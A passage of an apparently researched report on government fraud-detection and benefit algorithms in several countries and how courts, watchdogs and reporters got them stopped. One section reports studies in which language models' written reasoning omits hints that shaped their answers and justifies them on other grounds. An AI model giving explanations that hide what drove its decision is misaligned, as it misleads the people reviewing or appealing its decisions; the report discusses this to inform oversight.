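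The reporters then found a 2018 report by ISF, the agency's supervisory body, which had concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency had rejected that conclusion. ISF gave the reporters its data on 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, including 1,047 whom it had chosen at random. The random cases were what the reporters had lacked in Rotterdam, because they showed how often each group really made mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* compares the groups:

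| Comparison | How many times as likely to be selected | How many times as likely to be selected despite having made no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 |
| People with a foreign and a Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 |
| People without and with a degree | 3.3 | More than 3 |
| People below and above the median income | 3.0 | More than 3 |

The evidence of bias is clearest for women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. The model's flags were also right slightly less often for women. Its flags were right 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background, which an agency could cite in its defence. But the model selected people with a foreign background more often than their share of mistakes in the random sample would justify.

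The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. But it delayed payments during investigations, and Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes parents left without money for essentials. After the ISF report, the agency had designed its own fairness test. A group could fail the first step only if its share of the people selected had doubled or halved, or changed by more than 30 percentage points. The reporters calculated this would allow the model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

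The agency justified its secrecy by pointing to the scale of the fraud, which it estimated at more than half of the 1.3 billion kronor it wrongly paid out under this benefit each year. It had counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without checking whether the parent had meant to cheat. By that standard, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes were fraudulent, but with a cut-off of four days, the figure fell to just over 6%.

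The story came out in November 2024, and Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. The welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the agency no longer used it and had no plans to resume. In Australia, the government had similarly removed Masterton's debt before anyone could rule on it.

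According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had suspended the model to check whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. The agency also said that employers now sent it absence data, which it expected to be fairly accurate. An employer's record that a parent was at work on a day they claimed benefits for is evidence about that parent, whereas a risk score is based on how other people behaved.

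Sweden has not given up risk scoring. In February 2026 the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan (2026), said it planned to review its existing risk profile for sickness benefit and consider creating more, as the government had asked. The same month the national human rights institute, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter (2026), warned about a proposal to let the agency process more personal data for analysis and selection.

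### What happened afterwards

| Place | What outsiders obtained | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model file and, by accident, training data | Withdrawn in 2021; by 2023 the city was working on a new one |
| Amsterdam | Code and documents, plus totals from tests the city ran | Stopped in November 2023 after a three-month pilot |
| France | Two old versions, then the new model's code | Replaced in January 2026 by another model |
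| Sweden | Data on 2017 investigations, from the supervisory body | Withdrawn in 2025 for one benefit; a risk profile remains for another |

Published accounts of these four cases mention no refunds or compensation. Working out what anyone is owed is harder than it was with Robodebt. Someone investigators cleared may have lost sleep, privacy or weeks of payments, but has no false debt for the agency to cancel. Someone who had been overpaid still owed the money, even if the agency had unfairly picked them for investigation. The refunds to Dutch students show that a government can choose to repay people anyway.

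### Why people rarely learn that a model scored them

Most people with a risk score never hear from an investigator, so nothing prompts them to ask about it. Those who are contacted usually receive what looks like an ordinary request for documents. Swedish claimants did not know that an algorithm had flagged them. David Nolan of Amnesty International asked how they could be expected to challenge a process they were unaware of.

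Welfare recipients have nothing to compare a risk score with, unlike the pupils in England, who had their teachers' grades. Rotterdam repeatedly investigated Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, and found that she had done nothing wrong. She could see that the city kept suspecting her, but not that its model gave higher scores to mothers and to people with poor Dutch. Some recipients used their right under data protection law to ask how the city had processed their information. Even a complete answer would have covered only their own file, and the bias could be seen only by comparing it with other people's.

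## How long each correction took and who forced it

The eight systems below ran for between four days and about 12 years before the authorities stopped them. A dash means that no such event appears in published accounts.

| System | Start | First public warning | Stop | Admission | First redress | First sanction | Who made it impossible to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades, England | 13 Aug 2020 | Jul 2020 | 17 Aug 2020 | 17 Aug 2020 | 17 Aug 2020 | 25 Aug 2020 | Pupils and government MPs |
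| MiDAS, Michigan | Oct 2013 | By Apr 2015 | Aug 2015 | Late 2016, in part | By Aug 2017 | Jan 2017 | Unclear: appeals, a lawsuit and staff complaints |
| Home care, Arkansas | Jan 2016 | 2016 | 2019 | – | Feb 2017, for seven people | May 2018, contempt of court | State court |
| Fraud model, Rotterdam | 2017 | Unclear | 2021 | By 2023 | – | – | The city itself |
| Robodebt, Australia | Early 2015 | Dec 2016 | Nov 2019 | Nov 2019 | May 2020 | Mar 2026 | Claimants' lawsuits |
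| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2009 | Nov 2010 | Oct–Dec 2019 | By Dec 2020 | Dec 2020, for all parents | Dec 2019 | MPs, reporters and the highest administrative court |
| Student grants (DUO), Netherlands | 2012 | Jun 2023 | Jun 2023 | Mar 2024 | Nov 2024 | – | Reporters |
| Parental benefit model, Sweden | 2013 | 2018 | Summer 2025 | – | – | – | Reporters and the privacy regulator |

Some of these dates are judgment calls. The Dutch childcare case starts when the tax authority adopted the all-or-nothing approach, and the Arkansas case ends in 2019 because the state readopted its algorithm after a judge barred it in 2018. Several redress dates mark when money was announced, which was before it was paid.

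How long an algorithm's harm lasted depended on two delays with different causes: the time before the problem came to light and the time officials then took to stop it. DUO's formula ran for about 11 years before reporters revealed its pattern, then stopped within days. The Dutch parliament discussed ruinous childcare debts within about two years, but the tax authority kept creating them for almost nine more. Sanctions could take longer still. England's chief exam regulator resigned eight days after the grading formula ended, but the corruption findings on Robodebt came six years and four months after income averaging ended.

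### Why large groups often fail to act

A common explanation for such differences is that governments correct concentrated harm faster than dispersed harm. The reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped. This "free-rider" problem gets worse as the group grows. In a small group with large stakes, one member may stand to gain enough to do the work for everyone.

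A person has a financial reason to sue alone only if their own share of the winnings would exceed the cost of the lawsuit. The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), which is about A$2,000 each. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) reports that lawyers who challenged a home-care algorithm in Idaho spent over US$40,000 on experts and worked 2,000 hours. At an assumed US$200 an hour, the total comes to about US$440,000. No claimant would have a financial reason to spend that much to recover A$2,000, although together the claimants had more than a thousand times that cost at stake.

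Victoria Legal Aid could sue because public funding paid its lawyers. A class action instead pays one law firm and its backers out of the whole group's compensation.

Olson's theory explains who organises better than it explains whether organising stops a system. The 232 Dutch families in the CAF 11 case, a small group with large losses, found a lawyer and won in court, but the all-or-nothing approach lasted another 31 months. An agency can also settle with a small group and carry on, as the Australian government tried to do when it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt. England's pupils were a very large group, yet they protested within days.

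### Four measures of concentration

"Concentrated" can mean that each person loses a lot, that the harm reaches everyone at once, that people know they share a cause, or that they belong to a group politicians listen to. The scores below are judgements based on the evidence in each case. The last column counts only the time a system ran after somebody publicly warned about it.

| System | Loss per person | Harm arrived together | People knew of a shared cause | Social standing | Time after warning |
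|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Medium | High | High | High | 4 days |
| DUO | Medium | Low | Low until 2023 | Low to medium | Days |
| Michigan | High | Medium | Low | Low | About 4 months |
| Robodebt | Medium | Medium | High from 2017 | Low | Almost 3 years |
| Arkansas | High | Medium | Medium | Low | About 3 years |
| Sweden | Low | Low | Low | Mixed | About 7 years |
| Dutch childcare | High | Low | Low until 2019 | Low | Almost 9 years |
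| Rotterdam | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low | Unclear |

The size of each person's loss does not predict how quickly the correction came. Dutch parents had some of the largest losses and waited longest after the first warning, while most affected English pupils lost a single grade. The timing of the harm fits the pattern better. The English pupils were all affected on the same morning, while the Dutch families were affected one by one over a decade. Knowing that others had the same problem was not enough to bring a quick correction in Australia, where the #NotMyDebt campaign had shown by January 2017 that thousands of people were affected.

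Social standing probably explains part of the contrast between England and Australia. Nobody suspected the pupils of anything, but Robodebt treated its targets as people who had taken public money, so ministers could present complaints as the excuses of cheats. Commissioner Catherine Holmes thought that welfare fraud was minuscule and that politicians had given the public a different impression, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the royal commission's report. But people without high standing can also get a quick correction, as they did with DUO's formula, which mostly affected vocational students and students with a migration background.

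### Deadlines, costs, elections and liability

England's government also faced a deadline, because universities were filling their places and GCSE results were due three days after the reversal. In Australia the court set the deadline, and the government conceded two weeks before Deanna Amato's hearing. Dutch ministers could answer each letter or parliamentary question by promising to look into it, and no date forced them to defend the policy or drop it. Deadlines do not always help the people harmed. In Arkansas, the queue of people waiting for care gave legislators a reason to let the state bring back its algorithm.

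Arkansas also had no replacement ready, whereas the English exam boards already had a teacher's grade for every pupil. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could abandon stand-alone products, such as chatbots, much more easily than algorithms that other administrative work depended on.

Reversal cost the British treasury little, because most of the burden fell on universities and later applicants. The Australian government had to give up A$1.76 billion in debts, and the Dutch redress budget has reached €11.3 billion. These costs partly result from delay, though, since the Dutch government would have owed far less if it had acted in 2010. Sweden is a clear exception to the pattern, because its agency paid no refunds when it stopped using the model but still took seven years to do so after the first warning.

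Elections explain the inquiries better than they explain why the algorithms were stopped. England's last general election was eight months before the reversal, and the Australian coalition that started Robodebt also ended it. Australia's change of government in 2022 led to the royal commission, which produced the evidence for the second settlement and the corruption findings.

Authorities find it easier to stop using an algorithm when doing so does not mean admitting fault. Ofqual dropped its formula while maintaining that it had worked as intended. Michigan's agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases without accepting that the practice was illegal. Sweden's regulator closed its inspection without a ruling because the agency it was inspecting had withdrawn the model. The Australian government could not stop without admitting fault, because if averaging income could not prove a debt,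 hundreds of thousands of existing debts were invalid and it owed people refunds.

Eight systems are too few to separate all these explanations, especially since England had nearly every advantage at once. The two Dutch cases are a more useful comparison because the same state was responsible for both. DUO's students were no better organised than the childcare parents, but refunds were cheap and easy to calculate, and ministers had just seen a cabinet fall over a similar affair. As explanations, a deadline and an affordable remedy therefore have the most support, harm that arrives all at once has somewhat less, and the size of each person's loss has almost no support.

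### Why watchdogs' warnings seldom stopped a system

Official bodies examined at least six of the eight systems, but Sweden is the only clear case of a watchdog acting shortly before a system was stopped. The Australian Ombudsman's 2017 report helped the government defend Robodebt. The Dutch Ombudsman's report that year was right about the CAF 11 families, and the tax authority accepted its conclusions but kept the all-or-nothing approach. Michigan's auditors reported after the agency had stopped the practice, although their evidence added to the pressure to review old cases.

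Two Swedish watchdogs examined the same model. The agency using it rejected the 2018 findings of ISF, its supervisory body, but stopped using the model within months of an inspection by the privacy regulator. The regulator could order changes and impose fines, which ISF could not, and this probably mattered. ISF also contributed by giving reporters the data for an analysis they published seven months before that inspection began.

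Holmes found it disheartening that four institutions had failed to hinder Robodebt at all, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary. They were the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees how federal agencies handle their legal work. Agencies have to report significant legal issues to that office, so a department can keep a legal problem out of view by not reporting it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the office record its inquiries to agencies about this duty and receive proper funding. The commission also wanted the Ombudsman to have one of the Auditor-General's powers to obtain information, and to be able to refer questions to the new tribunal.

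Evidence from other countries also suggests that watchdogs rarely succeed alone. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study, examined 61 paused or cancelled systems that had been planned for public use or were already in it. Critical official reviews contributed to 12 of the cancellations, and in almost all of those cases the press had been critical too. Reviews can have more effect before an agency commits to a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside experts to assess crime-prediction software during a trial and then decided not to adopt it.

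### How much time concealment added

Nobody can know when a system would have stopped if officials had been honest, but the dates limit how much delay their dishonesty could have caused. Social Services misled the Australian Ombudsman in February and March 2017, up to 33 months before averaging ended. The Ombudsman already doubted that the scheme was lawful, so seeing the 2014 advice might have led him to say so publicly. It might also have changed little, because the government held similar draft advice from a law firm for 15 months without acting on it. Concealment mattered most because it kept the advice from people who would have used it, such as claimants' lawyers and senators.

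In the Netherlands, 31 months passed between Sandra Palmen's memo and the ruling that ended the all-or-nothing approach. Hiding the memo cannot explain most of that delay, because the memo dealt with one group of parents and repeated some criticism that a court had already made in public. The Swedish agency refused reporters' requests for 37 months. Its secrecy probably delayed the correction by much of that time, since the agency withdrew the model within a year of their story. In England, results day exposed Ofqual's formula, so secrecy could not prolong the harm, but it did prevent outsiders from testing the formula beforehand.

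Concealment also protected the people responsible. As with Mark Withnell, part of the evidence against Serena Wilson was her own testimony to investigators, which could not be used in a criminal trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that without it, a jury could not rule out that someone else had removed the 2014 advice from the reply to the Ombudsman. It took nine years to establish what she had done, and by then only a public finding was possible.

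### What studies of cancelled systems found

Redden and colleagues gathered their 61 examples in 2020 from experts, news reports and official documents in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America. They recorded every factor that contributed to a cancellation, so one system can appear in several rows:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked well enough | 31 |
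| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials were worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

The "legal action" row overstates the role of courts, because nine of its 19 cases were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Redden and colleagues found ten legal challenges, eight of them successful. Officials' own doubts played a larger part here than in most of the cases above, partly because the sample is different. About half of the 61 systems were banned pre-emptively or never got beyond planning or a trial, and 32 were in policing and justice, compared with 12 in welfare.

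Johnson and colleagues compared 40 campaigns against algorithms in business and government. When the paper was written, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and still used the other 16. Owners chose to drop most of the 24. When courts or regulators made an organisation stop, it took much longer, often several years. Critics often sue only after an owner has refused to listen, so the longer times do not show that courts themselves are slow.

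The same researchers found that consumer products were dropped faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. This finding and a case from Oregon both support the idea that awareness of a shared cause matters. Oregon officials decided to drop a child-welfare screening tool about two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. Most system owners did not reopen past decisions or pay compensation. In Arkansas, three people received US$460,000, while hundreds of others affected in similar ways got nothing.

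Both studies and the eight timelines rely on cases that became public. Few governments published registers of their systems, and Johnson and colleagues chose campaigns with enough public information to reconstruct events. Neither study would include a program that overcharges people by small amounts if those people never discuss the charges with each other. Including such cases would probably strengthen the argument that governments correct dispersed harm slowly or never.

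The timelines also leave out systems that are still running, so they tend to miss the longest cases and make corrections look quicker than they are. Statisticians call this right truncation. Other omissions make corrections look slower than they are, because an agency that finds a fault in testing and fixes it the same week has little reason to announce it.

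## Whether simple rules are easier to prove wrong than learned models

Some corrections may also have been slow because the calculations were harder to prove wrong. Anyone with the inputs can check a fixed rule by hand, which should make it easier to overturn than a learned model, but the cases only partly support this. Several very simple rules stayed in use for years, and outsiders exposed flaws in a complicated model once they could run it themselves.

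### The argument in three steps

To overturn a whole system, a challenger has to show three things:

1. A particular decision was wrong.
2. Whatever made it wrong also made other people's decisions wrong.
3. The law forbids it.

Robodebt's income averaging was fairly easy to prove wrong. Payslips could show that a claimant had not earned the average amount each fortnight, the software averaged everyone's income the same way, and the law assessed income by the fortnight.

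Each step of proving an error is harder when a learned model chooses whom to investigate. A risk score is an estimate, so a high score for an honest person does not prove the model wrong. The agency can reply that it expects many of the people it selects to be innocent.

It is also harder to show that other people suffered from the same flaw. Two people could get the same high score from Rotterdam's model for quite different reasons, so a bias appears only when someone compares many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people from each:

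*n* = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that get high scores. Suppose a model gives high scores to 10% of men and 12.5% of women, the same ratio that reporters found in Rotterdam when they changed only a person's gender. The researcher would need about 2,500 people of each gender. If the shares were 4% and 20%, about 60 from each group would be enough. Either way, the researcher needs a random sample and the score of each person in it. A campaign that collects volunteers' stories cannot supply these.

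The legal argument then needs the results of random checks, in case the agency replies that the group it selects more often also makes more mistakes.

### Simple rules that lasted for years

Robodebt's critics had proof that it was wrong, but nobody could make the government respond to it until the court cases. DUO's risk formula was also simple, but students could not check it because they had never seen it. Michigan's fixed rules were unpublished too, so lawyers had to work them out from their clients' cases.

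Outsiders found faults in more complicated systems once they could examine them, including coding errors in Arkansas's software and bias in Rotterdam's model. Reporters testing the Rotterdam model could score the same person twice with one trait changed. Nobody can test a caseworker this way, because the caseworker would remember the first file. A learned model that outsiders can run may therefore be easier to test for bias than the officials it replaces.

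Access to information mattered more than simplicity in these cases, but a simple rule takes less access to check. An outsider can check a fixed rule with the rule itself and a few people's records, but needs the trained model, many people's records and the results of random checks to check a learned model. Agencies can object to releasing any of this material, often on privacy grounds. One item can sometimes be enough, as a watchdog's data on past investigations was in Sweden.

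### Idaho's formula and the records behind it

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities and sets a yearly budget for each person. To calculate it, an assessor filled in a form, and software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at US$24,476.75. The software subtracted US$3,190.68 for her age, added US$8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the rest of the form.

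Anyone with the list of amounts could check that sum by hand. But the state had built the formula from past records with statistical software, so it was in effect a simple learned model.

In 2011 the state cut many budgets, by as much as 42% according to the plaintiffs' complaint, which Courthouse News reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula. A federal court ordered the state to restore the budgets and to let participants copy the documents it had used to calculate them. The order restored about US$30 million of care a year, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

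According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the lawsuit revealed that the state had started with 3,512 people's records and thrown out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record listed a budget of US$24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total.

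The state argued that the sample was still large enough. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were more to find. The state itself estimated that the formula gave too little money to between 10% and 15% of participants, or hundreds of people. When staff still reviewed disputed budgets, they raised 62% of them.

The woman could have checked every line of her budget and found the addition correct without discovering any of this. A formula can be easy to follow and still be wrong because of the data behind its numbers. To show that this one was wrong, her lawyers needed the state's records and an expert.

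The judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, violating their right to due process. This went further than the rulings in Michigan and Arkansas, which dealt with notice and procedure. The judge ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a better formula and test it regularly, but did not require it to be perfect. The state had never checked how many people received too little. An official testified that the state had always meant to test the formula, but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

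Idaho had also kept a scoring booklet out of appeal hearings. Assessors used it to rate what a person could do, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Families could look at the questions and answers but not copy them. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers to give. The judge thought a protective order could prevent most of that harm, and told the state to let people use the relevant pages at hearings. The dispute about secrecy continued for years over a newer assessment tool, and in 2023 a judge refused to let Idaho keep that tool secret (ACLU of Idaho, 2023).

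### When secrecy itself made a system unlawful

The Dutch government used SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. SyRI combined records from bodies such as the tax authority, municipalities and benefit agencies. It gave points for each suspicious feature, with more points for less likely features, and flagged anyone above a threshold. An analyst removed obvious mistakes, and the authorities could keep the remaining "risk reports" for two years without telling the people concerned.

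In *High-Risk Citizens*, Braun quotes a ministry spokesman's hypothetical example of a mistake. Without information about retirement homes, the program might flag all the pensioners in one for secretly living together as a household. The ministry said that in an actual project in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel, 62 of 113 flagged cases had turned out to involve no violation.

Civil rights groups, later joined by a trade union, sued the state in 2018. The state told the court that SyRI compared facts using a "simple decision tree", but would not disclose the tree because people could then adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not assess whether the description was correct. It accepted that the system did not use deep learning at the time, though the law did not rule it out.

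The court agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify linking people's records. But it held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. Without knowing the risk indicators, nobody could check whether SyRI was treating low income or a migrant background as a sign of fraud, and people could hardly defend themselves against a report. The court also objected to how much data officials could use without an independent check beforehand.

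The groups therefore won without proving that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone or discriminated. Secrecy about the system would have prevented them from proving either, but it became one of their best arguments. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit.

The ruling does not require governments to publish every fraud model. The court said that other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of transparency, so a government could perhaps keep its indicators secret if independent experts checked them. This would also address the state's concern that fraudsters could use the indicators to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable when a program looks for concealed income.

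### Spain's ruling on source code

The concern about fraudsters is much weaker when a program only applies published rules. Spain's BOSCO program checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, the program checks them against the legal conditions, and the company has to follow the result. The program gives no reason when it rejects an applicant.

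Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council told the ministry to hand over the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says the foundation revealed that year that errors in BOSCO were preventing eligible people from getting help. So outsiders could show that a fixed rule was failing without seeing its code, but Civio needed the code to check for other errors.

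Two lower courts refused to order the code's release. They accepted that copyright protected the program and that attackers could find unknown weaknesses in the code and use them to reach sensitive records, such as which applicants were victims of gender-based violence. Spain's Supreme Court overturned those rulings on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*.

The Supreme Court agreed that copyright applied, but held that the ministry still had to show that secrecy was justified and proportionate in this case. The judges thought it had not described the security risks precisely enough, and noted that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. Because BOSCO was automatic, any error in it would be repeated across applicants, and refusals without reasons made errors harder to notice.

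The judgment's most useful finding for other cases is that the ministry's description of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code could show whether the program's instructions matched the law. The judges did not establish a general right to source code, but said that transparency may require it "on occasion".

Almost seven years passed between Civio's complaint to the transparency council and the judgment, and the foundation says it still did not have the code at the end of 2025. The same judgment would have been less useful for a learned model, because code alone does not show what the model learned from its data.

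### When a language model writes the reasons

BOSCO gave rejected applicants no reasons. An agency could now use a language model, a program that generates text, to write a fluent explanation of each rejection. If a fixed rule makes the decision and the model only words the letter, an auditor can compare the letter with the rule. If the model also makes the decision, its explanation may not describe what led to the result.

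Researchers have tested whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their reasoning justified the choice on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

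Neither experiment involved government decisions, and newer models have replaced those tested, so the percentages may not hold for a system in use today. But the experiments show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of what caused a decision.

A person given a false reason might spend months disproving a fact that made no difference to the decision. False reasons would also make a common cause harder to find. If a model treated foreign-sounding names as suspicious, one letter might mention a missing document and another an inconsistent address, and a lawyer comparing them would see two unrelated problems. Robodebt's letters at least reflected the same calculation for everyone.

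Human officials also give reasons that are not the real ones, and a court can strike down a decision if the stated reason is legally inadequate, whatever the real one was. A written reason also gives people something to appeal against, which BOSCO's applicants did not have. But investigators can question an official under oath and read their emails, as they did in Australia. The better test for a language model is to change one fact, such as the name, and run the case again. The model may answer differently each time, so a tester has to run each version many times. The tester also needs the exact model, instructions and case file that the agency used. If the agency has not kept them, nobody can run the test, however detailed the letter was.

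## Whether these ways of correction would survive deeper automation

In most of these cases the government had automated one task, such as calculating a debt or choosing whom to investigate. People still drafted the policy, answered the phones, heard the appeals and replied to the Ombudsman. If software took over those jobs too, each way of correcting errors would lose some of the people it depended on, but might gain better records. Several systems that had problems in 2025 and 2026, mostly in Australia, give early evidence of what would happen.

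### Courts and tribunals

A tribunal needs a reasoned decision to review and the power to replace it with a better one. Australia's new system for allocating home care appears to limit that power. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each older applicant and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the Australian National Audit Office calls a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. The software then sets the person's place in the queue and assigns one of eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. The assessor cannot change either result, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

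An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that a departmental reviewer or tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the software sets the person's level again. The software applies fixed rules, so the person will get the same level if the second assessor records the same answers. An appeal can therefore correct a wrong entry on the form but not a wrong rule.

Some applicants have still won. Aged Care Guide reports that reviews had changed or set aside 132 results, or 59% of the 224 they ruled on, and upheld the other 92. Another 102 requests had no legal standing, and applicants had withdrawn 215. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so the 59% does not measure how often the tool errs.

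A bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Courts normally review a discretionary decision by asking what the decision-maker considered, which is hard to establish when no person made the decision. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

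The government wanted the NDIS bill passed by the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws*. By September, independent MP Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), on her website, described changes that "will require" recipients to rely on automated processes for some entitlements.

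Parliament can also cancel the effect of a ruling. The Greens, a minor party, say the government had to introduce legislation in 2025 to make the collection of more than A$4 billion in welfare debts lawful after the fact (The Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026)). A similar law after *Amato* could have let the government keep the debts it had calculated by averaging. Deeper automation would make such laws more tempting, because a faulty rule applied to more people creates a larger refund bill.

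On the other hand, automation could make a court victory more effective. An agency whose software recorded which rule produced each decision could list everyone affected by a ruling, correct the rule and rerun their cases within days. In Australia, six months passed between the *Amato* orders and the announcement of refunds. But an agency might not use its records, just as the Dutch log of automated letters went unused.

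### Inquiries

The royal commission on Robodebt could work out who knew what because officials had argued by email and kept earlier drafts of the Cabinet proposal. If one language model drafted such a proposal and another summarised the legal advice on it, fewer officials might read the lawyers' objections, and fewer emails would mention them.

If officials relied on machine-written summaries, it would be harder to hold anyone responsible. The corruption findings against Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson depended on proof that they had intentionally misled others. Misfeasance in public office also depends on an official's state of mind. An official who approved a summary without knowing what it left out might be careless, but would not be guilty of corruption or misfeasance.

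Officials' ignorance is already a problem in the aged care system. In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wrote that the health department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Questioning officials who do not understand a system will reveal little about its faults, even though they cannot conceal them.

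Automated work could also leave better evidence than meetings without minutes, such as those at the Dutch finance ministry in 2019. An official who instructs a language model does so in writing, and a system can keep every draft with its date. Investigators could see whether someone had told the model to leave out the legal advice, but only if the agency still had the records, and an agency worried about leaks could choose to keep them briefly. Someone must also still decide to launch a system, and an inquiry can question that person.

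Parliamentary questioning has worked quickly in the aged care case. Senators learned at a hearing that the department had not tried out the algorithm before introducing it, or consulted care providers or consumer groups before removing assessors' power to override it. The Ombudsman later found that the government's public statements about trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. By July 2026, about eight months after the launch, the Senate had passed a bill restoring the override, whereas in 2017 a Senate committee could only recommend suspending Robodebt. But the lower house, where the government has its majority, had not yet passed the bill.

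### Watchdogs

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman relied on officials who withheld the most important document. The office has done better since, partly because some officials have been more honest. The first recent case was the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has suspended, reduced or cancelled the benefits of job seekers who do not complete required activities. On 27 November 2024, employment department staff told the office that some cancellations might be unlawful, according to the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The welfare council ACOSS raised the same concern nine days later.

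In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, The Point reports. The agencies had not updated the system after Parliament changed the law. Parliament had also required the department to set up a framework of digital protections, but the department had not done so, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. In December, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that the department's approach to correcting the problem was not fair or reasonable.

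These investigations show that an ombudsman can catch an automated system breaking the law, at least when staff speak up. They are weaker evidence that an ombudsman can tell whether a system is accurate. In the aged care investigation, the Ombudsman did not measure whether the tool gives people the right level of care, and instead recommended an independent clinical evaluation.

There are good reasons to want one. The tool combines 11 tests, each of which sometimes gives a wrong result, as the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* points out. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95¹¹). Many of those errors would be too small to change anyone's funding, but an error of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. Experts also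 estimated how much support people with each set of answers should get, and nobody has published a check of those estimates against the care people turned out to need.

An auditor with a copy of the software could rerun a case with one answer altered and see how the funding changed, which no auditor can do with human officials. Clinicians could also assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results, and the auditor could compare their assessments with the tool's. After the royal commission, the government introduced a bill to give the Ombudsman access to agencies' computer systems, unless this would create an unacceptable security risk (iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*). The extra money was A$2.3 million over four years for the complaints team. That is not much for examining software across the government, although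 AI tools might help a small team read code and design tests.

Even a well-equipped watchdog could not make the government act. Ministers responded to the October report by pointing to an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. They also expect a new form of review for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

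### Reporters

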